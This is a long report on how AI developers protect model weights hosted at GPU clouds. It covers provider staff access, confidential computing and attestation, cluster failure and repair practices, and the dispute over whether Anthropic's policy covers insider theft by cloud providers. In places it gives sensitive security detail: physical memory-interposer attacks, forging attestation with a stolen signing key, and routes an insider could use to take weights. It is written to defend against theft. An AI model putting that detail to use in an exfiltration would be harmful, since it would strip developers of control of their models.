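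A provider can rank high on this list even if its staff have extensive access. The rating covers managed clusters, in which the provider does most of the administration, and security is only one of its ten categories, alongside others such as price, storage and reliability. It also leaves out the bare-metal arrangement that frontier labs reportedly prefer. Nebius reached Platinum even though there is no current public account of how its employees get into hosts.

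Buyers may not be asking GPU clouds about staff access to hosts. In the article praising hardware boundaries, CoreWeave's security chief recommended seven questions to ask any AI cloud before signing. They include whether the provider isolates tenants in hardware, how fast it patches flaws, and whether customers can manage the encryption keys for stored weights. None covers which of the provider's employees can log in to a host or who holds the passwords to its BMC.

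## Confidential computing: letting the tenant check instead of trust

Confidential computing aims to make a tenant's data unreadable to anyone who logs in to the host, so the tenant may not need to know who can log in. The provider's staff keep their root accounts, but the processor and GPU prevent them from reading the data. Amazon had to design its own server hardware to remove logins. A GPU cloud could instead buy chips with this protection built in, keep working much as it does now, and still offer an AI developer a promise close to Amazon's.

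Supporters also like that the tenant can test the protection. VentureBeat argues that customers of NVIDIA's newest racks can verify the racks' security cryptographically instead of relying on contracts. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the idea to weight theft. If software decrypts the weights only inside the protected hardware, a thief has to break the same protections that keep users' queries private. An AI company that sells privacy to its users would then have a commercial reason to maintain the defences around its weights.

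### How the tenant's key server releases the weights

In the most common form, the tenant's software runs in a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts that machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never hold. Intel calls its version Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP.

The weights wait in ordinary storage, encrypted with a data key. A second key, which never leaves the tenant's key server, encrypts the data key. The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic releases the data key in these steps:

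1. The provider's software starts the protected machine. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software that the machine loads, which changes if anyone alters that software.
2. The protected machine creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private, and keeps the private key to itself.
3. The hardware signs a report containing the fingerprint and the temporary public key. This is attestation.
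4. The protected machine sends the report and the encrypted data key to the tenant's key server.
5. The key server verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of software the tenant has approved. If they match, it decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the temporary public key, and sends it back.
6. The protected machine recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the weights.

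The temporary keys stop an attacker from using a copied report to obtain secrets. Someone with root on the host can copy every message that passes through it, including a genuine report, and send that report to the key server. They could not decrypt the reply, because only the protected machine holds the private key.

The GPU needs a report too. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, each GPU has a private signing key, fused into the chip at the factory, that no software or firmware can read. An NVIDIA service checks the GPU's report and the processor's measurements against a list of known good values. This check usually happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't delay users' requests. The report therefore shows what the machine loaded, but not whether someone has since exploited a flaw in it.

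The tenant can still undo all of this by configuring the key server badly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn against accepting a machine that runs in debug mode, because an attacker can watch what it does. The tenant must also withdraw approval from old software, or an insider could start a retired version with a known security hole, let it collect the key, and attack it through the hole.

The tenant should also avoid the provider's own key service, because the provider could bypass the service's rules. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline except when a machine needs to load the weights.

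### The processor, the GPU and the links between them

The weights have to stay protected at every stage. Encryption hides them from the host while they are in the processor's memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how they then reach the GPU. The driver inside the protected machine encrypts the data again and places it in memory that the host can see, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it. The processor's commands to the GPU also travel over an encrypted channel.

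The weights are unencrypted inside the GPU, where isolation protects them. The host can't read the GPU's protected memory, and NVIDIA disables the profiling tools that might leak its contents. GPUs that share a model exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between chips, and on Blackwell servers they encrypt that traffic too.

Accelerators without such features are harder to protect. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a way to attach one to the processor's protected area, but the data then travels unencrypted from the processor to the accelerator. They consider this approach vulnerable to some attacks.

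### What root and BMC access still allow

If the model runs in a confidential virtual machine, someone with root on the host can read only ciphertext. The same is true of someone who reaches the host through the baseboard management controller (BMC), as NVIDIA's own attack team did. That attack requires a restart, which on a protected machine would end the tenant's job and erase the data key, leaving the team with a shell but no readable data. If they altered the tenant's software before restarting, the software's fingerprint would change and the key server would not release the key.

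In confidential computing, the processor and GPU sign their own reports instead of relying on a separate Trusted Platform Module on the board, so control of the BMC alone shouldn't let anyone forge a report.

Insiders can still shut the machine down, refuse to start it, or copy the encrypted weights and hope to obtain the key later. They also control everything that enters the protected machine, including network traffic. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a bug in how the tenant's software reads this data could let an attacker run code inside the protected area, where the weights are readable. The tenant therefore has to keep that software small and well tested.

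Confidential computing also doesn't protect against people the tenant has let inside. If a GPU cloud's staff administer the operating system in the protected machine, as they often do on managed clusters, they can still read the weights. NVIDIA offers a form called Confidential Containers, which runs each group of programs on a Kubernetes cluster in its own protected environment. According to NVIDIA, a key broker sends the model's key into that environment only after attestation, so the host's operating system never gets the readable model.

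NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October 2026 for tenants who rent whole servers. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that it lets frontier developers run their own software on other companies' dedicated servers while hardware isolation and attestation protect the model. NVIDIA says this keeps the infrastructure provider outside the trust boundary. The main weakness of ordinary bare metal is the provider's control of the BMC or the data processing unit (DPU), and NVIDIA's product page doesn't explain what a provider with that control can still do.

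### Which chips support it, and at what scale

Support has grown from single servers to whole racks:

| NVIDIA hardware | What it can protect |
|---|---|
| Hopper servers (H100, H200) | Up to 8 GPUs in one server, in a mode called Protected PCIe |
| Blackwell servers (B200, B300) | Up to 8 GPUs in one server, with encrypted NVLink |
| Grace Blackwell racks (NVL72) | Supported since October 2026 in racks of 72 GPUs |
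| Rubin servers (NVL8) | Supported since October 2026 in servers of 8 GPUs |
| Vera Rubin racks (NVL72) | 72 GPUs, 36 processors and their links as one domain |

NVIDIA made the eight-GPU Hopper mode generally available with its CUDA 12.8 software. Sina's report on the October 2026 additions doesn't state how many GPUs in a Grace Blackwell rack a tenant can protect as a single unit.

The scale matters because the largest models, such as Kimi K3, don't fit on one server. Asad and Grunseid explain that Blackwell's protected mode blocks GPUs from sending data straight to a network card, so traffic between servers has to take the slower encrypted path through the processors at both ends. They didn't measure the delay, but they expect it to make some common ways of serving large models harder. A Vera Rubin rack could put the 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 in one protected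 domain.

Tenants have been able to rent these racks from CoreWeave since 1 October 2026, according to Patrizio (2026) in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services*. Sina lists CoreWeave, Azure, Nebius and Nscale among the clouds that support NVIDIA's confidential computing, and says Google has extended support to its Grace Blackwell racks. Sina doesn't specify which machines are covered at the other four, so a tenant would have to ask.

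A rack is also harder to check than a server. An abstract for a talk at the CC Summit (2026) in June describes the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one trusted system. NVIDIA has a solution for several machines at once, but the abstract doesn't explain how it works.

### What it costs in speed

In 2025 Hazy Research found that protection added just under 1% to response time for a 32-billion-weight model with long inputs. The test used a research prototype on an earlier generation of chips.

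The most detailed measurements come from Asad and Grunseid, who ran the same work on eight Blackwell B200 GPUs in June 2026 with protection on and off. With protection on, a well-configured server lost 1 to 3% of its output, while one running standard, unpatched software could lose 30 to 40%. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and assumed the protection was secure. They work for Confidential.ai, whose name suggests it has an interest in the technology.

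They traced much of the larger loss to the commands the processor sends. Each takes about 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 microseconds under protection, so the extra time for each step of text generation is roughly

extra time ≈ number of commands × 12 microseconds.

One common serving program sent about 185 commands per step, for which the formula predicts a delay of 2.2 milliseconds. The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds, on a step that normally takes 4.5. Recording the commands once and replaying them as a batch removes most of the delay. Another popular program lost 34 to 39% of its performance because protection forced the GPU to wait while each new token was copied back to the processor. A patch that moves the copying to a separate worker cut the loss to under 1%, but as of June 2026 it was not yet standard in the programs that most companies use.

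Encrypting traffic between GPUs causes a slowdown that software can't remove. Protection slowed a model with 229 billion weights by about 3% when it was spread across eight GPUs. Using four GPUs halved the slowdown and kept 94% of the speed. The slowdown also varied with answer length, from 14% when the model wrote 256 tokens to about 1% when it wrote 2,048, because most of the encrypted traffic occurs while the model reads the prompt. Training slowed by 10 to 13%, and by 24% in one test that used a lower-precision number format.

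NVIDIA's test on eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs found performance losses of 1.0 to 7.5%. The company advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, which only two of its 14 measurements reached. A developer that loses 3% needs about 31 more GPUs for every 1,000 to make up for it, while one that loses 35% needs about 540. For a valuable model, the extra GPUs are easy to justify at 3% but probably not at 35%, so a tenant should test its own software before deciding.

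Confidential computing also leaves the tenant with fewer tools for finding faults, because profilers that trace activity inside the GPU don't work. Engineers have to rely on measurements taken from the CPU.

### Anthropic's design for running a model on someone else's host

Pattern Labs (now called Irregular) and Anthropic wrote their 2025 paper for a developer that wants to host its model with a cloud provider without giving the provider the weights. They assume that an attacker controls every machine and network outside the protected area, including the host. That covers a malicious administrator, a stolen staff account and a provider that acts against its customer.

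The provider runs an ordinary program on the host, which starts the protected area and passes messages to it through one narrow channel. Inside the protected area, a small loader fetches the encrypted weights, obtains the key and runs the model. The loader contains no secrets, so all the parties can inspect its source code. Because the loader has to read the weights, it must use them only to run the model.

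This shifts trust to whoever builds the loader. If the provider builds it, the developer can't be sure that the provider hasn't added code to leak the weights, even if the published source looks clean. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, which produces exactly the same program each time, so the developer can build its own copy and compare the two. The problem is smaller when the developer rents the machines and supplies all the software itself, although an attacker who breaks into the developer's build system could still plant malicious code.

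The paper is a reference design and doesn't claim that Anthropic uses it. It covers running a model but not training one, and it leaves out the security of the links between accelerators, though Blackwell's encrypted NVLink now fills part of that last gap. NVIDIA offers evidence that a very large tenant will accept the general approach. Apple is extending Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests from its users' devices, to Google Cloud with NVIDIA's confidential computing. Apple aims to protect users' data, but the same checks let a company run on another company's hosts without relying on the host's assurances about who can log in.

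### Shutting out the tenant's own staff

Amazon uses attestation for a different purpose. AWS's promise of no operator access also covers the data that customers send to a GPU, but it doesn't cover a tenant's own administrators, who may be easier to bribe.

AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* tells tenants how to close this route with an attestable machine image, a template for a virtual machine whose contents the tenant can later verify. The tenant removes all interactive access, includes only software it trusts, makes the storage read-only and puts a firewall inside the machine. The machine then accepts only a fixed set of authenticated and logged requests. When it starts, a component called NitroTPM signs a report of what the machine has loaded, and the tenant's key server can release the weights' key only to machines that match the approved image. Amazon's Mantle applies a similar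 idea to the company's own model service.

A stolen administrator password is much less useful once there is nothing to log in to. Whoever can approve a new image or change the rules for releasing the key now holds the power administrators had. A tenant would need to require two people for each of these actions, because otherwise one dangerous account would remain in place of many.

This is less convenient for the tenant, as it was for Amazon on its hosts, because the tenant's engineers can't log in to a stalled job to see what went wrong. The tenant also can't use the NitroTPM report to check on Amazon, because NitroTPM is part of Amazon's own system. A report signed by Intel, AMD or NVIDIA hardware lets the tenant check without relying on the provider's word.

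### Trusting the chipmakers, and the people who can open the server

That check shifts the tenant's trust to the chipmakers, whose work outsiders can't easily inspect. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's system, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) cite proprietary components, undocumented functions and complex interaction between processor and GPU as obstacles. A tenant can turn the protection on with a single command but can't see most of what the command does.

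The GPU's protection may also fail if the processor's does. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending models against the most capable states, notes that Blackwell relies on the processor's protected mode to isolate its memory and verify its code. Someone who breaks Intel's or AMD's protection could therefore reach the weights without finding a flaw in the GPU. The draft calls for accelerators that can deny the host access by themselves.

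Thiergart and colleagues also point out that commercial products of this kind are not built to resist physical attacks. In late 2025, several academic teams defeated protections in Intel and AMD machines by placing inexpensive hardware between a server's processor and its memory. One attack, TEE.fail, recovered secret keys from up-to-date systems, in some cases including the keys that sign attestation reports. Intel and AMD replied that they did not design these features to stop physical attacks.

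These attacks require opening the server, so they don't help someone who has only a root login or a BMC password. But a thief who stole the signing key from one server could use it to forge a report for an unprotected machine, and a key server that accepted the report would release the key to the weights. The tenant can reduce this risk by accepting reports only from processors it has registered, which forces the thief to attack one of the tenant's own servers.

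That leaves the provider's technicians, who have the time and the access. To install such a device, they would have to take the server out of service, which a tenant might notice. But servers in a large GPU cluster often go out for repair, and if one comes back with a new GPU, the tenant has little reason to suspect that anyone touched the memory.

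## Whether failing GPUs require staff on the host

Most GPU failures need only a restart, a predefined command or a new part, so staff don't have to log in to the host. Large clusters have many failures a day, which is a common argument for keeping staff logins, but only a few of those failures need an expert at a command line. The provider can usually clear the tenant's weights off the server before that expert logs in.

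### How often the clusters fail

The best-known figures come from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. Meta had planned 47 of them, for example to upgrade firmware. The other 419 were unexpected, which works out at one about every 3.1 hours (54 × 24 ÷ 419). Each one matters because the GPUs in a training run work in step, so a single faulty chip can stop them all. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have

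(419 ÷ 54) × (100,000 ÷ 16,384) ≈ 47 unexpected interruptions a day.

Meta's breakdown of the causes attributes 148 of the 419 interruptions to faulty GPUs and gives this share as 30.1%, but 148 is 35.3% of 419. The percentage is probably wrong, because the counts add up to 419 while the percentages add up to less than 100. If so, GPU faults of all kinds caused about 64% of the interruptions, not the 58.7% that Meta gives.

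Engineers have since published data on newer and larger clusters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes training at two scales at Meta. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a South Korean cluster that runs Lablup's management software. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers training a model on NVIDIA's GB300 racks. Microsoft Research's *SIGMA* (2025) describes accelerators so new that their software was still changing.

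| Cluster | What the engineers counted | Events per 1,000 chips per day |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 H100 GPUs (Llama 3) | 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days | 0.47 |
| About 32,000 GPUs at Meta | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day | 0.29, assuming eight GPUs per server |
| About 100,000 GPUs at Meta | One failure every 18 minutes | 0.8 |
| 504 B200 GPUs | 17 failures in 55 days | 0.61 |
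| 6,144 GB300 GPUs | 103 recoveries in 20.2 days of running | 0.83 |
| More than 1,600 new accelerators | 5.52 disruptions a day | At most 3.5 |

These rates are only roughly comparable. For example, Meta counted stopped jobs, while Lablup's 17 failures include cases where performance only degraded. Even so, the rates for established chips differ by at most a factor of three, and the new accelerators failed at about four times the highest of those rates. At 100,000 GPUs, Meta's rate comes to 80 failures a day, compared with 47 based on the Llama 3 figures.

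### Restarting the job

At these failure rates, nobody could log in and repair each server while the job waits. Salpekar and colleagues found that a full restart takes up to 10 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. With a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute restart leaves 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time. They raised the share of time spent training to 80% by having software restart only the group of GPUs that contains the faulty server while the other groups continue.

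During the 54 days of the Llama 3 run, Meta needed "significant manual intervention" only three times, or for 0.7% of the unexpected interruptions. Nanos, Nishball and Patel assume in *CoreWeave*, their SemiAnalysis review of that company, that the phrase means restarting the job from its last saved copy. That seems unlikely, because a single GPU failure could already force such a restart, and automation handled all but three of the interruptions. But the figure probably describes how Meta got the job running again, so engineers may still have logged in to the broken servers afterwards.

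Reflection AI gives a fuller account for a later run on about 10,500 GPUs. Of 99 recorded failures, software resolved 89 and people resolved two. Seven automatic attempts were cut short, and there is no record of who fixed the remaining one. Manual work included stopping a program that kept crashing and marking a server as unhealthy when the software was slow to do so. An engineer can do both from the cluster's scheduler, without a shell on the server.

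Automatic restarts often fail to get training going again. They succeeded in only four of the 12 series of automatic retries that Lablup studied. Most of the rest failed because of software or network problems that restarting couldn't fix, and one series failed 30 times in a row. Median downtime was 1.9 hours when automatic retries succeeded and 3.3 hours when people restarted the job. That comparison is based on four automatic recoveries and 17 manual ones, and Lablup makes the retry software.

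### What each repair requires

Repairs differ greatly in the access they need:

| Repair | Typical fault | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the program | Tenant's software reads an invalid memory address | None for the provider; the tenant's scheduler can do it |
| Reset the GPU | Uncorrectable memory error, or a failed link between GPUs | A fixed command |
| Reboot the server or cut its power | Server can no longer detect a GPU, or its operating system freezes | A fixed command, sometimes sent through the baseboard management controller (BMC) |
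| Update firmware or drivers | A known bug in a drive's firmware | A fixed command that installs an approved version |
| Reseat or replace a part | Failing GPU, cable or drive | A technician who never logs in |
| Debug an unknown fault | Wrong results or slowness with no error code | An expert reading logs, sometimes with a shell |

NVIDIA's driver simplifies the first three repairs by recording faults under numbered codes, most of which have a standard fix. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) lists the fix for each code and whether the contents of the GPU's memory survive the fault. The contents survive faults that need only a program restart but are lost in those that need a reset or reboot. An engineer who arrives after a fault that needs a reset or reboot should therefore find no weights in GPU memory, though a copy cached on the server's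 flash storage would still be there.

The lists don't always agree. For one kind of contained memory error, Lablup prescribes a program restart, while the Dynamo list prescribes a GPU reset. Both are fixed commands, so the disagreement is no reason for staff to log in. Of the 17 failures that Lablup recorded, ten had an error code with a listed fix, two were unreachable servers, and five, including cases of slow performance, had no code.

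A person or program still has to order the reset or reboot. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 855 days of data from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with mostly older GPUs. One memory error persisted for 17 days because no monitoring software triggered a reset. In another case, a server needed only a reboot, but recovery took 23 hours because the operators first had to drain it, letting its existing jobs finish while giving it no new ones. Better monitoring and spare servers would have helped in these cases, but letting staff log in to the host would have added little.

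Firmware updates can run without a login too. Meta's cluster upgraded firmware and Linux kernels automatically during the Llama 3 run. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) found that software problems accounted for 46% of the repair tickets on a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs, hardware for 41%, and the building or its environment for 13%. A provider can often fix a software fault by reinstalling a known working image, though some faults will come from the image itself.

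Replacing a part requires physical access, but the technician doesn't need an account on the server. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes software at Google that uses a faulty machine's test results to identify which of its more than 100 replaceable parts has probably failed, then gives the technician repair instructions. For a faulty processor, the technician first removes and reconnects it, then replaces it, and finally replaces the main board if the fault persists. The machine is offline throughout. Better diagnosis also means fewer visits in which someone could open the server.

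The best reason to give staff a shell is open-ended debugging. Salpekar and colleagues describe silent data corruption, in which a server produces wrong results without reporting an error. Numerical faults of this kind caused 5.5% of the interruptions on Meta's 32,000 GPUs, and investigators took between several hours and several days to find each cause. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion suddenly jumped in value, and engineers traced the jump to the server that held that part of the model.

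That kind of tracing requires inspecting the weights. On a rented cluster, the developer, who already has them, would do this, and the provider would need to know only which server to remove. Meta then tests suspect servers by running a training job that should give identical results every time. A provider could do the same with a test model on a server it has already erased.

Some problems that look like hardware faults are caused by the developer's own mistakes. Microsoft Research lists three failures that took 4, 11 and 14 days to diagnose. One came from a numerical bug in the training software, and the other two came from poor choices in the design of the model or its training. Even with root access to every server, a provider's administrator would have struggled to find any of them.

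### Repair without an engineer on the server

The most developed repair systems combine these steps. CoreWeave's controllers replace broken servers without a tenant's request and also try to identify the faulty component. According to Nanos and colleagues, if several servers connected to one switch port report errors at the same time, the software treats the switch as the likely cause. If an error follows a server after technicians move it, the likely cause is the server or its cables. A repaired server boots from a clean system image sent over the network, then waits in a queue to join a cluster.

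The clean image protects the next tenant, but it may be installed too late to protect the previous tenant's data from repair staff. To speed up loading, CoreWeave can cache a tenant's stored files across the flash drives of its GPU servers, and that cache could include pieces of a model. Nanos and colleagues don't say whether the software erases the cache before anyone works on the server, so a tenant should ask.

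CoreWeave still employs people for the hard cases. Its job advertisement *Bare Metal Support Engineer* is for staff who can debug firmware, drivers and hardware, analyse logs in depth, and direct technicians in the data centre. The engineer who diagnoses a fault is therefore separate from the technician who handles the hardware. Much of the engineer's work is reading logs, which a provider can copy off the server automatically. Error codes and temperatures are safe to copy, but a dump of the server's memory could contain weights.

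A tenant can also run much of the repair process itself. Reflection AI built a service that detects faults and removes the affected server from use. The service tries a reboot, then a power cycle, and hands the server to the vendor if neither works. NVIDIA's NVSentinel also removes and repairs faulty servers. A repaired server must pass a stress test of 2 to 2.5 hours before it rejoins the cluster. Reflection AI reports that its provider promptly fixed most crashes caused by power faults, but doesn't say whether the provider's staff had logins.

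The large cloud companies have gone further with the same chips. Google tested its diagnostic software on half of a group of live H100 machines and kept its older rules for the rest. Wen and colleagues report that the software diagnosed 93.9% of H100 cases without an expert, up from 83.1% under the rules. It cut average repair time by 18.3%, but the test included only 225 H100 repairs, so the true reduction could be much smaller or larger. For one of Google's own TPU chips, the software diagnosed 82.8% of cases without an expert.

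The remaining 6.1% of H100 cases go to expert technicians. If all 80 daily failures on a 100,000-GPU cluster became repair cases, the experts would handle about five a day. The real number is probably lower, because a restart resolves many failures.

Handing faulty servers from one system to another can waste a lot of time. When Microsoft Research connected its training cluster to Azure's internal repair system and automated the steps in between, the average time to return a faulty server to use fell from 116 hours to 12.

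### The operators' reply

Operators can fairly answer that these systems work best on well-understood hardware. On the new accelerators that Microsoft Research studied, many faults had no defined code and appeared only as vague errors or silent hangs. Diagnosing them often took an expert and manual log analysis. Google also had difficulty with the H200 when it became generally available. Its diagnostic software got about 72% of repair cases right, and its hand-written rules got about 60%. Four months later, the software reached 94%.

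The case for expert access is strong during a chip's first months, which is also when the largest AI developers want to rent it. But the expert can usually work on a drained and erased server. The exceptions are faults that appear only under a heavy load. Nanos and colleagues explain that GPU racks often fail because the chips and their connections expand and contract together as they heat and cool, so tests on a single server can miss the fault. CoreWeave reproduces these conditions by running long test jobs across several servers. The tests have to run a large model to generate enough heat, but it can be any large model.

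Some faults affect the whole cluster, which an operator can't drain without stopping the customer's work. Lablup describes a storage bottleneck that appeared with 60 servers but not in tests with two to four. Staff from five organisations found the cause by looking at the same measurements, which shows that shared monitoring can replace at least some shared access. Reflection AI had several power failures that disabled every server at once. These storage and power problems start outside the GPU host, so access to the host's memory is unlikely to solve them.

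Operators also point to the cost of idle chips. Microsoft Research calculates that a six-hour recovery on 2,048 accelerators wastes more than 12,000 accelerator-hours. At $3 per GPU-hour, the example price that Nanos and colleagues use, those hours cost about $37,000. A stalled cluster of 100,000 GPUs would cost $300,000 an hour.

These sums apply only while a job is stopped, and it needs to stop only until a spare server takes over. After that, the repair delays a single machine. Keeping an eight-GPU server out of service for an extra day, so that staff can erase it and reproduce the fault elsewhere, costs 8 GPUs × 24 hours × $3 per GPU-hour = $576. That is a small price for keeping an engineer away from a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train.

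Spare servers also cost money. Cui and colleagues measured 99.5% availability per GPU server and estimated that a large system would need 5 to 20% extra capacity to cover failures, which in their example costs over $1 million a month. But operators need most of that capacity whether or not staff can log in, because a broken server is unavailable either way. Reflection AI recovers some of the cost by running its main job on 16 of the 18 servers in each rack and less urgent work on the other two until it needs them as spares.

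Small providers have the most trouble automating repairs. Google's older system relied on many hundreds of rules that its engineers had to maintain, and few GPU clouds could match that. When SemiAnalysis tested providers in 2025, some had first tried to install the job scheduler Slurm only about a week before handing over their test clusters. Those providers probably have no automated repair.

A small cluster also has fewer failures. Lablup's 504-GPU cluster had one about every three days, so staff could drain and erase each faulty server by hand. The main constraint is spare machines. Lablup had three spares among its 63 servers, and other work often occupied them. Without a free spare, an operator has a strong incentive to log in and fix the broken server while the tenant's model may still be on it. A developer renting a small cluster could reduce this risk by paying for more spares. The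 provider could also use Microsoft's open-source repair platform.

### Parts that go back to the maker

Technicians may send a part they can't repair back to its manufacturer, and a third company's staff would then handle hardware that once held the model. A returned GPU shouldn't contain weights, because its memory loses its contents without power, but a returned flash drive might.

NVIDIA requires the AI clouds that follow its rules to sanitise data between tenants and whenever they replace hardware. For drives, the rules call for a cryptographic erase between tenants, in which the drive destroys its encryption key and leaves only ciphertext. Providers must also reset the Trusted Platform Module, which may hold a key for unlocking the server's disks.

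A broken part may not respond to these commands. Salpekar and colleagues report that a firmware bug at Meta left drives read-only, so nobody could overwrite their data. Drive faults caused 4.4% of the interruptions on Meta's 32,000 GPUs, so a large provider will regularly have failed drives. NVIDIA's rule doesn't specify what to do with a drive that can't erase itself. The provider could destroy it, but might then lose a free replacement under warranty.

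The drive's built-in encryption protects the data only if the key that unlocks it stays with the provider. If the drive unlocks itself when it powers up, whoever receives it for repair can read the files. If the tenant has encrypted the weights and kept the key off the server, a returned drive contains only ciphertext, even if nobody erased it.

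## Whether a provider without logins could still take the weights

A cloud provider can run and repair its servers without letting staff log in, but it still controls them. It writes the software that runs them, holds the keys that sign that software, and employs the technicians who open the cases. An employee acting alone, against the provider's wishes, could use these powers to steal the weights. So could the provider itself, or several senior people working together who can give orders to everyone else.

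Designs without logins mainly stop an employee acting alone. Amazon says its staff have no command that returns a customer's memory from a Nitro host, but Amazon decides which commands exist and could add one. NCC Group likewise concluded that Google as an organisation could still extract data from Private AI Compute.

Rules that require several people to take part are also weaker when the request comes from someone senior. Suppose a theft needs two colleagues to approve a software change, and each has a 0.1% chance of being willing to steal. The chance that both are willing is 0.001², or one in a million. If a senior manager orders the change and gives a plausible reason, the colleagues only have to comply. If each would comply half the time, the chance that both do is 0.5², or 25%. In the other 75% of cases, at least one colleague refuses and may tell someone, so the rule helps mostly by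 creating witnesses.

### The dispute over Claude's weights

On 18 November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, posted *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) there, accusing the company of breaking its own safety policy. The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI. In the version then in force, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic undertook to make its more dangerous models "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and it listed corporate espionage teams among those attackers.

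Habryka argues that an executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could order an espionage team to take Claude's weights. These companies offer Claude in so many regions that the weights must sit in many of their ordinary data centres. The team would have almost unlimited physical access, because the company could alter its own entry logs or direct a new copy of the model to a machine of its choosing. Anthropic probably has no cameras of its own in these data centres and no logs it can trust. With that much access, a competent team could read the weights from the machine's memory.

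Habryka objected that Anthropic had promised something it wasn't doing, not that its defences were reckless. He had sent Anthropic roughly the same argument a month or two before he published it.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied the same protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions, but he could not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant that a provider could not extract the weights even with an executive's backing. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered that a May 2025 policy change dealt with the concern. That change excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the promise. Anthropic defined them as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access.

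Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that Habryka's scenario fell outside the policy. He doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI became far more capable. At AI's current level of capability, he worried mainly about terrorists working alone or in small groups, and he thought keeping out most opportunistic attackers would contain that threat.

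Much of the argument was about what "insider" meant. Habryka had asked between five and 15 people, and they took it to mean people who work at Anthropic. He estimated that the policy's broader wording would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, where he had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky said he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights and didn't know why the policy's wording was broader. On his reading, the policy does cover attacks by a provider's employee who can touch the machines but isn't authorised to access the weights. He had the impression that Anthropic was protected against such people, though he didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka thought Anthropic probably wasn't protected against them.

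Another commenter cited Amazon's Nitro System as a counter-example, pointing to NCC Group's favourable review, and argued that physical access to a server doesn't give someone access to the data on it. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success. He noted that Anthropic's own paper with Pattern Labs describes the protections data centres would need against such attackers, and said that most of them weren't standard practice. He guessed that a "mildly sophisticated" security team could read the weights from the median rack that runs Claude.

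NCC Group's finding covers what an employee can do with the system as Amazon built it. Habryka is considering theft by the company itself, which built the system and can open the case, so the finding doesn't settle whether Amazon could take the weights. The attacks on protected processors in late 2025 support his general point that physical access can defeat commercial protections. However, he cited no attack on a Nitro server, and his view of the median rack is a judgement based on reading and conversations with people in the field.

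Habryka also estimated a chance of about 50% that at least one of the three companies had a capable espionage team. He put the chance that any of them would, within the next year, consider trying to steal a competitor's weights worth the risk at about 6%. That year ended in November 2026, but the second estimate is hard to check because a successful theft might never have become public.

The entrepreneur Max Hodak objected on Twitter that a company caught doing this would lose far more than it could gain, and that its executives would go to prison. Habryka replied with a hypothetical case. Suppose that 30% of a company's share price depends on having the best model, that theft makes this 10 percentage points more likely, and that the chance of getting caught is 10%. The expected gain is

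30% × 10% = 3% of the company's value.

If getting caught would cost a share L of the company's value, the expected loss is 10% × L, so the theft pays whenever L is below 30%. Hodak in effect objects that L is much larger and that the executives would also face personal consequences. Habryka pointed to Volkswagen, whose staff cheated on emissions tests despite similar risks.

By the same formula, if the chance of getting caught rises from 10% to 50%, the theft pays only when L is below 6%. An AI developer can do little about a provider's temptation, but it may be able to make a theft more likely to be detected.

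### What Anthropic's policy covers now

Habryka suggested three fixes. He preferred that Anthropic openly exempt the major compute providers. Failing that, it could replace the word "insider", or at least define it clearly. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, doesn't mention the staff of compute providers and no longer contains the detailed list of attackers on which Habryka based his complaint.

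Anthropic's Risk Reports, which the new policy requires every three to six months, still contain the exclusion. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic described a programme meant to stop corporate espionage but not sophisticated insiders, whom it defined, as before, by their access to systems that process weights. It didn't specify whether a provider's technician counts. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, found the same exclusion in the next report. Anthropic added that no frontier developer yet protects its models against such insiders, and it expects the problem to grow as it takes on computing capacity from providers whose security varies.

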